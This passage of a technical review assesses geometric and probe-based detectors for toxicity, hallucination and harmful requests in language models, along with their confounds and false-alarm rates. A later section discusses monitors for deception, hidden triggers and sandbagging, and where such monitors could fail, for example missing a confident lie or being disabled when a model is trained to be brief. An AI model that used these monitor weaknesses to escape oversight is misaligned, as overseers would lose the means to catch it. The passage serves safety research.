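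None of this conflicts with the claim about dense attention, because Prasad and colleagues changed the training data and counted weights, while Cosentino and Shekkizhar kept the weights fixed and changed the prompt.

**Vectors within one answer.** Ma and colleagues recorded the last token's vector at every step while models answered general questions. The estimated dimension fell with depth, often to below ten, but models with a lower dimension were not reliably better at reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore combined it with two other quantities into a score,

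$$\mathcal{H} = \log(D_{\text{world}})\cdot\frac{V}{e^{0.1\,D_{\text{stim}}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{stim}}$ is the dimension within answers, $D_{\text{world}}$ is the dimension of the embedding table, and $V$ measures the volume that an answer's vectors fill. The score's rank correlation with published results exceeded 0.9 on every benchmark.

Much of that correlation could come from model size. $V$ includes the length of the vectors and adds up contributions from every direction in which they vary, so it tends to be higher for wider models and longer answers. Ma and colleagues compared the score with versions that left out some of its parts, but the number of parameters would be a more demanding baseline. $D_{\text{world}}$ is also unreliable for embedding tables that contain a group of short vectors. One control shuffled the tokens in an answer and repeated the measurements. If it shuffled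 the recorded vectors, it couldn't have changed the results, because neither the dimension nor $V$ depends on their order.

Zhang and colleagues also measured vectors within answers, but compared layers rather than models or answers. They trained a classifier to recognise patterns such as ABBA in one set of words and tested it on a different set. It worked best in the middle layers, where the dimension was low. So low dimension may accompany abstraction at a particular depth, even though it doesn't identify the better model.

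Anderson counted principal directions in the last layer of an 8B model and a 70B model. From the smaller model to the larger, the number fell from 501 to 274 in law and from 237 to 235 in science, and stayed at 501 in mathematics. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises legal reasoning into a simpler form but leaves mathematical and scientific reasoning unchanged.

The main measurement uses the vector at the end of each question, before the model has written any reasoning, so it describes how the questions differ, not how the model solves them. The value 501 is also suspicious because it occurs in three of the eight conditions. Anderson reports the ratio of this dimension to the dimension within a single answer, and dividing by that ratio gives 51 within answers in four conditions. Both repeated values would result if the software had computed only 500 and 50 principal components and never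 reached 95% of the variance. The dimension for mathematics may therefore have changed without affecting the measurement. Anderson also did not compare correct answers with wrong ones, so the study can't show that low dimension improves reasoning.

An older paper, *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024), comes closest to a direct comparison. It used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors from 5,000 prompts per test. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, the dimension fluctuated or rose until prompts had about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, it peaked where accuracy was at or near its best. This partly supports Cosentino and Shekkizhar, and it measures intrinsic dimension itself rather than their attention count.

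Janapati and Ji then fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples per test instead of putting examples in the prompt. The dimension was generally lower than with examples in the prompt, yet average accuracy was higher on all eight tests. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 76% after fine-tuning and 59% with ten examples in the prompt. They cite concurrent work by Doimo and colleagues in which fine-tuning raised the dimension. Accuracy can thus improve while the dimension rises or falls, depending on how the model learned the task.

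## Detecting toxic text from MLP regions

The main attempt to use MLP regions for AI safety is a detector for toxic text, such as insults, threats and hate speech. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) ran texts through Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, summarised the regions the tokens fell in, and trained simple classifiers on the summaries. They titled the paper *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*, then changed "Solves" to "Helps Solve" for the version published in 2024.

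### Seven numbers per layer

For each token, the method records the share of gates that are on and the distance to the nearest gate boundary at every layer. It then takes the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the shares over all tokens in the text, and the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distances. This gives seven numbers per layer, so with 32 layers, a text of any length becomes a list of 224 numbers.

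Take a prompt of two tokens, with normalised vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and a layer with three gates, whose weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, −4). The gate signals are the dot products:

| Token | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Share on | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −7 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weight vectors have lengths 1, 2 and 5, so the first token is at distances 1, 1 and 0.2 from the three boundaries. The seven numbers for this layer are:

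| | Share of gates on | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.67 | not used |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.57 |

(The standard deviations follow the published code, which divides by the number of tokens minus one.)

This summary discards most of what defines a region because it records how many gates are on but not which ones. Two texts that switch on entirely different gates can therefore get the same numbers.

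Some of the numbers also depend on the length of the text, because a minimum over more tokens tends to be lower. With random weights, the smallest distance over 100 independent tokens would be about a hundred times smaller than for a single token. The minimum distance could therefore largely reflect text length.

### The mixed dataset and the results

The harmless texts in the main test were 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large collection that includes code, patents and court opinions, and 15,000 general knowledge questions from the Dolly dataset. Some of the toxic texts were comments from Wikipedia discussions that human raters had labelled toxic for the Jigsaw challenge, a public competition. The others were the same Pile documents with one toxic sentence inserted at a random position. These sentences came from Toxigen, a dataset of hateful statements about groups of people.

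Balestriero and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 224 numbers and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the numbers from the first three layers. They compared both with six existing toxicity classifiers:

| Detector | AUC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, all layers | 99.18% | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-7B, first three layers | 94.68% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | 98.45% | 0.066 |
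| Mistral-7B, first three layers | 93.73% | 0.006 |
| Best existing classifier | 82.08% | 0.008 |
| Worst existing classifier | 65.20% | 0.008 |

The running text gives 95.68% for the first three layers of Llama-2. This must be a misprint for 94.68%, because only that figure matches the 12.6-point lead over the best rival that the text also gives.

The three-layer version is as fast as the small competing models because it runs only the first tenth of the network. Even the full version would add little computation to a system that already runs Llama-2 on every prompt, because Llama-2 computes the gate signals anyway.

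In a second test, a linear classifier had to assign the six Jigsaw labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The table gives the average AUC over the six:

| Share of training labels used | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| 5% | 82.7% | 81.4% |
| 10% | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 91.6% | 91.8% |

With all labels, the features from Llama-2 scored 96.3% for severe toxicity and 88.5% for the general toxic label. An appendix table for the competition's official test set gives a much higher average, 99.88%. That average is hard to reconcile with the other results and with the researchers' view that Jigsaw contains many wrong labels, which should keep a detector from matching the labels almost perfectly.

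### Recognising the source instead of the toxicity

Balestriero and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same 224 numbers to identify a text's source. The seven sources were code, mathematics, legal documents, biomedical abstracts, patents, Dolly questions and clean Jigsaw comments. The average AUC was above 98%. For Llama-2 with a linear classifier, the AUC was 99.3% for the Jigsaw comments and higher for the other sources whose scores are legible in the appendix, such as 99.8% for code.

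The classifier needed very few labels. When the researchers kept 1% of them, the training set had only one labelled mathematics text, though the classifier could also use the unlabelled texts. The AUC for mathematics was still 99.3%. Any one of the seven statistics, from any layer, was enough to recognise mathematics.

This matters because source and toxicity overlap in the main test. The main text lists clean Jigsaw comments among the harmless examples, but according to an appendix table caption, the main test excluded them. If so, every Wikipedia comment in the test was toxic.

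A program that recognised only a text's source could then score well by ranking Wikipedia comments highest, Pile documents next and Dolly questions lowest. Suppose half of the toxic texts are comments and half are altered Pile documents. The program ranks the comments above every harmless text. It ranks the altered documents above the 15,000 questions but level with the 20,000 original documents. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 25/35, or 71%, for the altered documents and about 86% overall, although the program can't tell a toxic text from a harmless one from the same source.

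The appendix table shows what happens with clean Jigsaw comments among the harmless texts. The AUC of the linear classifier is 89.8% for Llama-2 and 88.1% for Mistral, and random forests do slightly worse. Balestriero and colleagues blame mislabelled comments for the poorer separation that they see in a plot of this larger dataset. Some comments labelled clean are plainly abusive, but mislabelling would have to be very common to explain the whole drop. If a share $f$ of the harmless texts were really toxic and ranked like the other toxic ones, the AUC would fall from 0.99 to

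$$0.99\,(1-f) + 0.5f,$$

which equals 0.90 only if $f$ is about 18%. The loss of an easy cue is a simpler explanation for much of it.

A document's source alone can't explain an AUC of 99%, so the classifier must also have detected the inserted sentences. But a sentence about an ethnic group in the middle of a patent is out of place even if it isn't hostile, and the minimum, maximum and standard deviation over tokens are sensitive to a few unusual tokens. Inserting harmless sentences into the same documents would show whether the classifier responds to toxicity or to any out-of-place sentence.

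The comparison with existing classifiers is also uneven. The region classifier was trained on 70% of the mixed dataset, while the existing classifiers were not trained on it at all. Most of them were trained on Jigsaw comments, which are short and toxic as a whole, but were tested on long documents with one toxic sentence. Small models like these also usually accept at most 512 tokens, so they may not have processed some of the inserted sentences.

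The Jigsaw labels provide the fairest evidence, because all of those comments come from Wikipedia. An AUC of about 90% on these labels shows that the region statistics carry some information about toxicity, or at least about the words in toxic comments.

### The baseline that is missing

Balestriero and colleagues did not compare their method with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Such a baseline is easy to build. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, averages the vectors of all tokens in a model's response and fits a logistic regression at each layer.

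The comparison would be informative because the region statistics are functions of the MLP's input vectors, so they can't contain information that those vectors lack. If a probe on those vectors did as well on the same texts, the regions would be a compact summary but not a better source of information. If the region statistics did better on texts from an unfamiliar source, that would be a reason to use them, since a classifier with 224 inputs has fewer ways to fit accidental details than one with 4,096 per layer.

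Two other baselines would be just as useful: the same statistics computed in a Llama-2 with random weights, and a classifier that only counts words. In the earliest layers, a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself, so an average over tokens is close to a weighted word count. That could explain why three layers were nearly enough.

Probes on other datasets reach similar scores. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes the last token's vector at every layer, multiplies it entry by entry with the vectors of prompts that describe toxic aims, and trains a small neural network on the products. The AUC was 0.99 over seven models, so region statistics are not necessary for a score that high, though the two methods can't be compared directly because they were tested on different texts. For Llama-2-7B, the accuracy was 96.3%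 on one dataset and 92.8% on another. The false positive rate on the first dataset was 3.7%, which would mean about 37 false alarms for every toxic prompt if one prompt in a thousand were toxic.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B to recognise harmful prompts. The probe ran in under a millisecond. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 99% on one dataset but 83% and 84% on two others. A detector may not need the internal vectors. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses only a model's scores for each possible first token of its reply.

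### What happens on unfamiliar datasets

Probes share the region classifier's weakness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Their accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on malicious prompts from other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 29% of the prompts in one of these other datasets and 42% in another. When trained on a different malicious dataset, it caught 8% and 15%.

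A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, mostly with more than 95% accuracy. The probes had largely learned how the malicious datasets phrase their requests. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent but keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probes still classified around 80% or more of these prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy on two of the datasets rose to 96% and 98%.

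Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect across 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. With the usual random split, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC over all held-out prompts was 0.912. In three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

Like the region statistics, the vectors contained information about which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier could identify the dataset with 89% accuracy from the raw vectors and 97% from sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made detection on held-out datasets slightly worse, by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made no difference. Some of the information about danger therefore seems to lie in the same directions as the information about source, so one can't remove the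 confound simply by deleting those directions.

The mixed dataset of Balestriero and colleagues allows this kind of test. One could train on toxic and clean Jigsaw comments and test on Pile documents with and without an inserted sentence, then do the reverse. ParaDetox would allow a stricter test. It pairs toxic sentences with polite versions that have the same meaning, so both classes have the same source and topic and roughly the same length.

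### Toxicity inside the network

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, used ParaDetox and a second dataset to look for the layers that respond most to toxic text, and found different layers in different models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average MLP activations for toxic and neutral text differed most in the early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a gradient-based measure identified layers 19 to 23, near the output. A detector that reads only the first three layers may therefore work less well in some models than in others.

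A detector can also either summarise whole layers or pick out single units. *Whispering Experts* (2024) ranks units by the AUC each achieves alone in detecting toxicity, then weakens the top-ranked units while the model generates text. Weakening up to about 4,000 units lowered toxicity and preserved perplexity, but setting more than 2,000 to zero increased perplexity and began to increase toxicity again. *Redefining Experts* reports that features combined over a layer are more robust signals of toxicity than single units. This supports using layer-wide statistics, but it doesn't show that shares of open gates are the best ones to use.

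Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, connected toxicity with regions more directly. They trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, which classified Jigsaw comments with 94% accuracy, though this means little because most of the comments are harmless. They then searched the MLPs for units whose output vectors point in the probe's direction, and found some that make insults and swear words more likely.

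Next they used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, to teach the model to avoid toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed and the toxic units remained, but the residual stream had shifted so that it activated them less often. Lee and colleagues describe this shift as a move out of the regions where the units are on, and cite Balestriero and colleagues as their inspiration.

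To test the explanation, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic units by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while perplexity stayed the same. This is good causal evidence that training had bypassed the units without removing them. It is weaker evidence about regions. Lee and colleagues describe the change as enlarging the regions, but under their definition, which leaves out biases, it doesn't move the boundary at all: $10\,w\cdot x$ is positive exactly where $w\cdot x$ is. The change mainly makes a unit about ten times stronger wherever it is already on. (GPT-2's units do have biases, so the real boundaries shift somewhat.)

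### Safety training and the attention count

Balestriero and colleagues also report that Llama-2's safety training was less reliable on prompts with a higher attention count. They found this correlation in a small set of prompts that also differed in content. Content can affect both the attention weights and the answer, so the correlation doesn't establish that a high count weakens safety training.

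The researchers suggest that safety training covers only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and that the uncovered part grows exponentially with the dimension. However, they did not measure which parts the training covered, and the attention count is not the dimension of that space. At most, the correlation makes the count a possible warning sign. Testing its usefulness would also require computing the count for many ordinary prompts and checking how often it is high when nothing goes wrong.

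## Detecting falsehood and other unsafe behaviour from geometry

Toxic text usually contains telltale words, but a false answer can read exactly like a true one. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, and many researchers have looked for signs of them in a model's internal vectors.

### The local dimension of one answer

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) expected false answers to have a higher intrinsic dimension than true ones. They reasoned that true answers resemble ordinary human writing, which is regular, while an invented answer mixes the human text of the question with the model's own text.

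Yin and colleagues use Levina and Bickel's formula without the final averaging over the cloud, so each answer gets its own score:

1. They run the question and the answer through the model and take the last token's vector at one layer.
2. They find its 500 nearest neighbours among the vectors of other answers to questions from the same dataset.
3. They put the distances into the formula and treat a high result as a sign of a false answer.

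They use the layer just after the one with the highest overall estimates. A refined version corrects for uneven density by repeating the estimate with different numbers of neighbours and extrapolating to zero distance.

They tested Llama-2 on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, two of which supply a text containing the answer. The table gives the average AUC when the prompt contains no worked examples. Semantic entropy, the strongest competing method, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

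| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, refined | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| Local dimension, plain | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| Classifier trained on internal vectors | 61.4% | 61.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 54.0% | 57.6% |

The score is less local than its name suggests. With 2,000 answers, 500 neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and detection worked best when the neighbours included nearly all of it. At that scale, a high score may only mean that an answer is unusual. For example, the formula gives an estimate of about 6.1 for a vector with neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10. If the vector moves 10 units at a right angle to the lines joining it to its neighbours, the distances become 12.8, 13.5 and 14.1, and the estimate more than doubles to 13.4, even though the neighbours haven't moved.

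*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later tested the score on five question-answering datasets and found almost no signal. The average AUC was 53.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55.8% for Mistral-7B, both instruction-tuned. On TriviaQA, which both studies used, it was about 50%, the same as guessing.

One possible reason is that the last token is a poor place to measure. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or changing its answer, until it reached the 30-token limit. Measuring at the end of the first sentence improved every method that Wang and colleagues tried. But Mistral usually stopped by itself after one sentence, and its score was hardly better, so this can't be the whole explanation.

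Wang and colleagues use dimension more modestly, to choose the layer for a trained probe. They take the earliest layer where the TwoNN estimate peaks, skipping any peak that the estimate soon exceeds. A small neural network trained on that layer's vectors had an average AUC of 72.5% for Llama and 85.3% for Mistral. Choosing the layer by the probe's error on held-out data gave 72.5% and 84.6%, so the main gain on these datasets was in computing time, which fell from 30 seconds to 10. On two summarisation datasets the gain in AUC was larger, about 2 points for Llama and 6 for Mistral.

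### Labels and answer length

The two studies also labelled answers differently. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the word sequence it shares with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. They report similar results with other criteria. Wang and colleagues accepted exact matches and used a language model to judge the rest.

ROUGE-L penalises long answers. If the reference is a two-word name and the model gives it in a correct 20-word sentence, the answer contains the whole reference, but only a tenth of the answer's words match. The combined score is $2\times0.1\times1/(0.1+1)\approx0.18$, so the answer counts as false. A detector that responds only to length will then seem to detect falsehood.

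*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the size of this effect. Three people checked 200 answers from Mistral-7B. They judged 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as false to be false, compared with 74% of those that a language-model judge marked as false. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary data. When the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's, the AUC of effective rank as a detector fell from 92.5% to 67.8% for Mistral on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The AUC of EigenScore, which measures how widely the internal vectors of several sampled answers spread, fell from 87.3% to 66.9%.

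Both scores correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the model. The next table gives the average AUC on three datasets, using the judge's labels and five worked examples in the prompt:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| EigenScore | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| Length of the answer | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 72.1% | 71.3% |
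| Semantic entropy | 77.3% | 73.2% |

Wrong answers were longer in these tests, so length is a legitimate clue. Adding effective rank improves detection by less than one point and, unlike counting words, requires access to the model's vectors.

### Do wrong answers spread out or collapse?

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score of the same name that needs only one text and no neighbours. It takes the vectors of all the text's tokens at one layer and counts the singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ of the largest. With singular values of 10, 6, 4 and 1 and $\tau=3$, the score is 3. The idea is that a false claim conflicts with what the model has stored, so the vectors must encode both the claim and what contradicts it, which takes more directions.

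On two collections of human-checked texts, the AUC ranged from 57% to 67% for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These figures are for each model's best layer, so they are somewhat optimistic. The score can't exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues warn that text length may influence it. Attention sinks also complicate the score. It is computed from unnormalised vectors, so the first token's very long vector can set the threshold for all the other directions.

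In *D2HScore*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern, with wrong answers less spread out. They measure the average distance of an answer's token vectors from their centre, and how far the vectors of the most attended tokens move from layer to layer. Both measures were lower for Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with AUCs of 74% and 76%. They interpret this as a collapse of meaning.

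Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, find more spread again, but in a different cloud:

| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | One vector per answer, near the answer in question | Local dimension | Higher |
| Raimondi and colleagues | All tokens of one text | Number of large singular values | Higher |
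| Ding and colleagues | All tokens of one answer | Average distance from the centre | Lower |
| Sharma and colleagues | One summary vector per answer, many answers | Effective rank | Higher |

These results can all be correct. Halving every vector, for example, halves the distances from the centre but leaves the other three measures unchanged. The explanations conflict, however, since falsehood adds content to the vectors in one and removes it in another. Researchers seem to have found plausible explanations for effects of either sign, so the explanations deserve little weight until someone tests them independently.

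A mundane explanation for Sharma and colleagues' result is that there are more ways to get a question wrong than right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effective rank of the wrong answers was 2.0 to 2.2 times that of the right ones across the layers used for detection. The ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6 when they compared one right and one wrong answer to each question. It was largest in the embedding table, before the model had processed anything, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the wider variety of words in the wrong answers.

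Sharma and colleagues also show that a weak detector can have a high AUC. Each question in their data has ten sampled answers, and some questions are much harder than others. A detector that only recognises hard questions will rank most wrong answers above most right ones, but it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is right. They therefore also compute the AUC within questions. For HARP, an earlier trained detector, the AUC on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B was 79.6% overall but 67.8% within questions. For their own trained detector, the figures were 89.2% and 82.7%.

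### Attention maps

Other detectors use attention weights instead of token vectors. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats each head's weights as a network of connections between tokens and computes the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes flow through the network. In statistical tests, these eigenvalues differed significantly between true and false answers in more heads than an earlier attention score did. But the tests counted each head's ten eigenvalues as separate examples, while the earlier score supplied only one, and a difference of the same size is more statistically significant when there are more examples.

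Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, later showed that the eigenvalues have a much simpler meaning. No token can attend to later ones, so the Laplacian has only zeros above its diagonal, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is therefore

$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii},$$

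where $s_i$ is the sink score, the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens, and $a_{ii}$ is the attention it pays to itself. Take three tokens with the attention weights (1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The sink scores are 0.83, 0.15 and 0.2, and the eigenvalues are −0.17, −0.05 and 0. No spectral calculation is necessary.

Binkowski and colleagues then trained a linear classifier directly on the highest sink scores in each head. Across four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, its AUC was between 76% and 90%. It beat six other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 cases, usually by a point or less. The top sink was almost always in the prompt, typically the special token at the start of the text. Adding the next few sinks, which were often in the answer, improved detection noticeably.

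Answer length wasn't among the six alternatives, although sink scores depend on it. If every token spread its attention evenly, the first token's sink score would be 0.29 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 100. Binkowski and colleagues describe their signal as correlational and leave open whether changing the sinks would make answers more accurate.

### Refusal and harmful requests

Experiments that change the outputs of separate components in mixture-of-experts models suggest that refusal of harmful requests has two routes, one through the expert MLPs and a more context-dependent one through attention. A monitor that reads only MLP regions or only attention weights could therefore miss one of these routes.

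In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the residual stream while the model wrote its reply. They found that disguised harmful prompts lie close to harmless ones, but the residual stream vectors drift towards the harmful region once the model starts to comply.

Their detector begins with 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. In each of eight layers, it describes the two groups by their centres $\mu_B$ and $\mu_M$ and their covariance matrices $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_M$. The risk of a new vector $z$, after projection to fewer dimensions, is

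$$r = (z-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(z-\mu_B) - (z-\mu_M)^\top\Sigma_M^{-1}(z-\mu_M).$$

Each term is a squared distance from a centre, measured relative to the group's spread in that direction. The detector averages the risk over eight tokens and the eight layers, smooths it over time, and raises an alarm when the smoothed risk stays above a threshold for three steps. It then pauses the reply and prompts a language model, by default the monitored model itself, to classify whether the text so far is harmful.

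The risk formula is closer to an ordinary probe than it looks. If the two groups had the same covariance $\Sigma$, the quadratic terms would cancel and leave

$$r = 2\,z^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_M-\mu_B) + \text{constant},$$

which is a linear classifier. Only the difference between the two covariances adds curvature. Liu and colleagues compare their system with separate safety models and other defences, but not with a linear probe on the same vectors, so the value of the curvature is unknown.

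On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 95% of attempts to obtain harmful replies failed. That figure includes attempts that the models would have refused anyway. Most alarms that stopped a reply came within its first 18 to 33 tokens. For Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues also ran the two stages separately on harmless prompts, many of which merely sounded dangerous:

| Version | Added false alarms, in percentage points | Added time per reply |
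|---|---|---|
| Geometry alone | 18.4 | 0.8 ms |
| Language-model judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0 | 750 ms |
| Geometry, then judge | 1.0 | 190 ms |

The low false-alarm rate comes from the judge, and using the geometry to decide when to call it saves about three quarters of the time. This may be the most realistic role for a geometric score, since many false alarms are acceptable in a fast first filter if a better test follows.

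### Deception, hidden triggers and awareness of tests

None of these detectors has been tested directly on deliberate deception, hidden triggers that switch a model to harmful behaviour, deliberate underperformance, or a model's awareness that it is being tested. Results on hallucination can't replace those tests. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one isn't lying, and a detector of unusual or uncertain answers could miss a confident lie.

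Raimondi and colleagues come closest with a test on false texts that the model identified as false when asked. The AUC rose from 67% to 73% for Llama-3-8B but hardly changed for Llama-2-7B. The models were reading these texts, not generating deceptive ones, and the test used only texts for which asking the model already worked. Ma and Wolfinger found that middle layers can contain the right answer when the output is wrong, although misleading prompts caused those errors.

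Researchers could test directly whether a score detects deception by instructing a model to give wrong answers to half of a set of questions it can answer, then comparing these answers with honest mistakes of similar length. If the score separated wrong answers from right ones but not deliberate errors from honest ones, it would be detecting errors, not deception. Hidden triggers are even harder to detect, because a reference sample of ordinary texts probably contains no example of the triggered behaviour.

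### Steering along a curve

Geometry can also guide interventions. The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which moves the activations in a straight line. If the activations that represent a quantity lie on a curve, that line leaves the curve. Manifold steering, which the interpretability company Goodfire explored in 2026, moves the activations along the curve instead.

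On the earlier curve in six dimensions, the points for $t=0$ and $t=\pi$ are $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,1,0,-1,0)$. The midpoint of the straight line between them is $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$. It is 1.41 from both ends, which are the closest points on the curve, and 2.45 from the point for the intermediate value, $t=\pi/2$. A model steered to this midpoint therefore receives a vector that is unlike any on the curve and does not represent the intermediate value. Steering along the curve would give it the point for $\pi/2$, which is $(0,1,-1,0,0,-1)$.

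In their line-break experiment, Gurnee and colleagues jumped between two points on a real curve. They could find the curve because the character count is known for every token. Nobody has a comparable scale for how honest a reply is, so applying the method to honesty would first require texts whose honesty varies by known amounts. A fair test would then compare straight and curved moves of the same size, to separate the effect of the path from the effect of a larger disturbance.

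### What a safety monitor needs

A monitor has to score one input at a time. The D-Score and the attention detectors can do this, and so can local dimension if a reference sample is available. The effective rank of all wrong answers can't be used this way because it describes the group as a whole.

The score should also beat simple alternatives on the same data, including answer length, asking the model, and a linear probe. So far, trained detectors have done much better than untrained geometric scores. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, their trained detector had an AUC of 79% to 92%, compared with 48% to 71% for EigenScore. Their detector uses a geometric method that compresses layers and vector entries separately, but ordinary principal components did about as well when given all the training data.

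Results must also hold for new topics and models. In its original study, local dimension transferred fairly well between datasets, with an AUC that stayed above 72% when the neighbours came from a different dataset. But the average dimension rose during Llama-2-7B's instruction tuning, so a fixed threshold would probably need resetting after further training. When Sharma and colleagues applied their detector to another model without adjustment, its AUC fell to 44–64%. It recovered to 77–87% after they learned a mapping between the two models from responses that both had processed.

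A causal test would show whether the signal helps produce the behaviour. For attention sinks, one could change the attention weights on the sinks that the classifier relies on and check whether the accuracy of the model's answers changes. A monitor can work even if the signal plays no causal role, but a signal that only accompanies falsehood may disappear when the model's style changes. For example, if false answers stand out because they are long, training the model to be brief could disable the detector without making the model more truthful.

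Finally, the false-alarm rate has to suit the rarity of the behaviour. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is bad, and the monitor catches a share $t$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The best D-Score result caught 18% of false texts at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Among a million texts of which 1,000 are false, it would catch 180 and raise 49,950 false alarms. The table applies the same calculation to the detector of Liu and colleagues, taking 95% as the share caught and the added false alarms as $f$:

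| Detector | Caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 is bad | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Score, best result | 18% | 5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Drift of vectors, geometry alone | 95% | 18.4% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Drift of vectors, then judge | 95% | 1.0% | 49% | 8.7% |

If one input in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 95% of bad inputs needs a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Liu and colleagues' full system raised no false alarms on 200 ordinary instructions, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless inputs without an alarm.

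These detection results come from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and many of the answers were very short. Wang and colleagues limited them to 30 tokens, and Sharma and colleagues to 64. The strongest models of 2026 write far longer outputs and carry out tasks over many steps. They also make fewer simple factual errors, and this lower base rate means that a larger share of alarms would be false. Their developers keep the weights private, so only the developers can compute these scores, and they would have to publish the error rates.
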